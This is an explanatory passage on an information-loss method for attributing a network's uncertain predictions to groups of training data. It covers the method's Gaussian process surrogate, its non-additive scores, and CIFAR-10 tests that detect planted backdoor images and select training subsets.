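A trained network gives one fixed output, which has no entropy. The surrogate is therefore a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction a normal distribution and measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of the network's gradients on them. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance, so the score for removing a group S of training examples simplifies to ½ log(variance without S / variance with all data). If removing S doubles the variance, the score is about 0.35 nats.

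These scores aren't additive, so they can represent redundancy. Suppose the model estimates one number, with a prior variance of 1, from two measurements that each have a noise variance of 1. The variance is 1/3 with both measurements, 1/2 with one and 1 with neither. Removing either measurement alone loses 0.20 nats of information, but removing both loses 0.55, more than twice as much. A linear surrogate would have to add the two separate losses and predict 0.41.

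The variance of a Gaussian process depends on the inputs, not the labels. A mislabelled image can have a large slope, and so a large share of V, because the network makes a large error on it. Information loss scores the image only by how much including it narrows the prediction. The two scores would therefore attribute an uncertain prediction to different data.

Searching for the best group takes a lot of computation, so Tailor and colleagues also use a simpler score, information gain, which measures how much S would reduce the entropy if it were the only training data. The two scores agree when the assumed noise is large. In a test on CIFAR-10, they planted 50 altered images per class that made the network misclassify any picture with a certain pattern in the corner. The top 50 images ranked by information loss were all planted, as were 97% of those ranked by information gain, 6% by influence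 functions and 1% by TRAK. Simply comparing the network's internal representations reached 98.5%.

Training on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for 500 random images and 23.2% for 500 chosen by influence functions. Much of the influence functions' deficit came from choosing too many images from some classes, but information gain still did better after a correction for this.

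These experiments test whether the scores find useful or responsible data, but not whether the entropy of a real ensemble rises by the predicted amount. That amount depends on the assumed noise level, which Tailor and colleagues tuned over twelve orders of magnitude. One could check the prediction by training two small ensembles, one on all the data and one without the highest-scoring group. If the score measures what it is defined to measure, the second ensemble should disagree more on the target than the first, and the increase should be larger than it would be after removing a random group of the same size.
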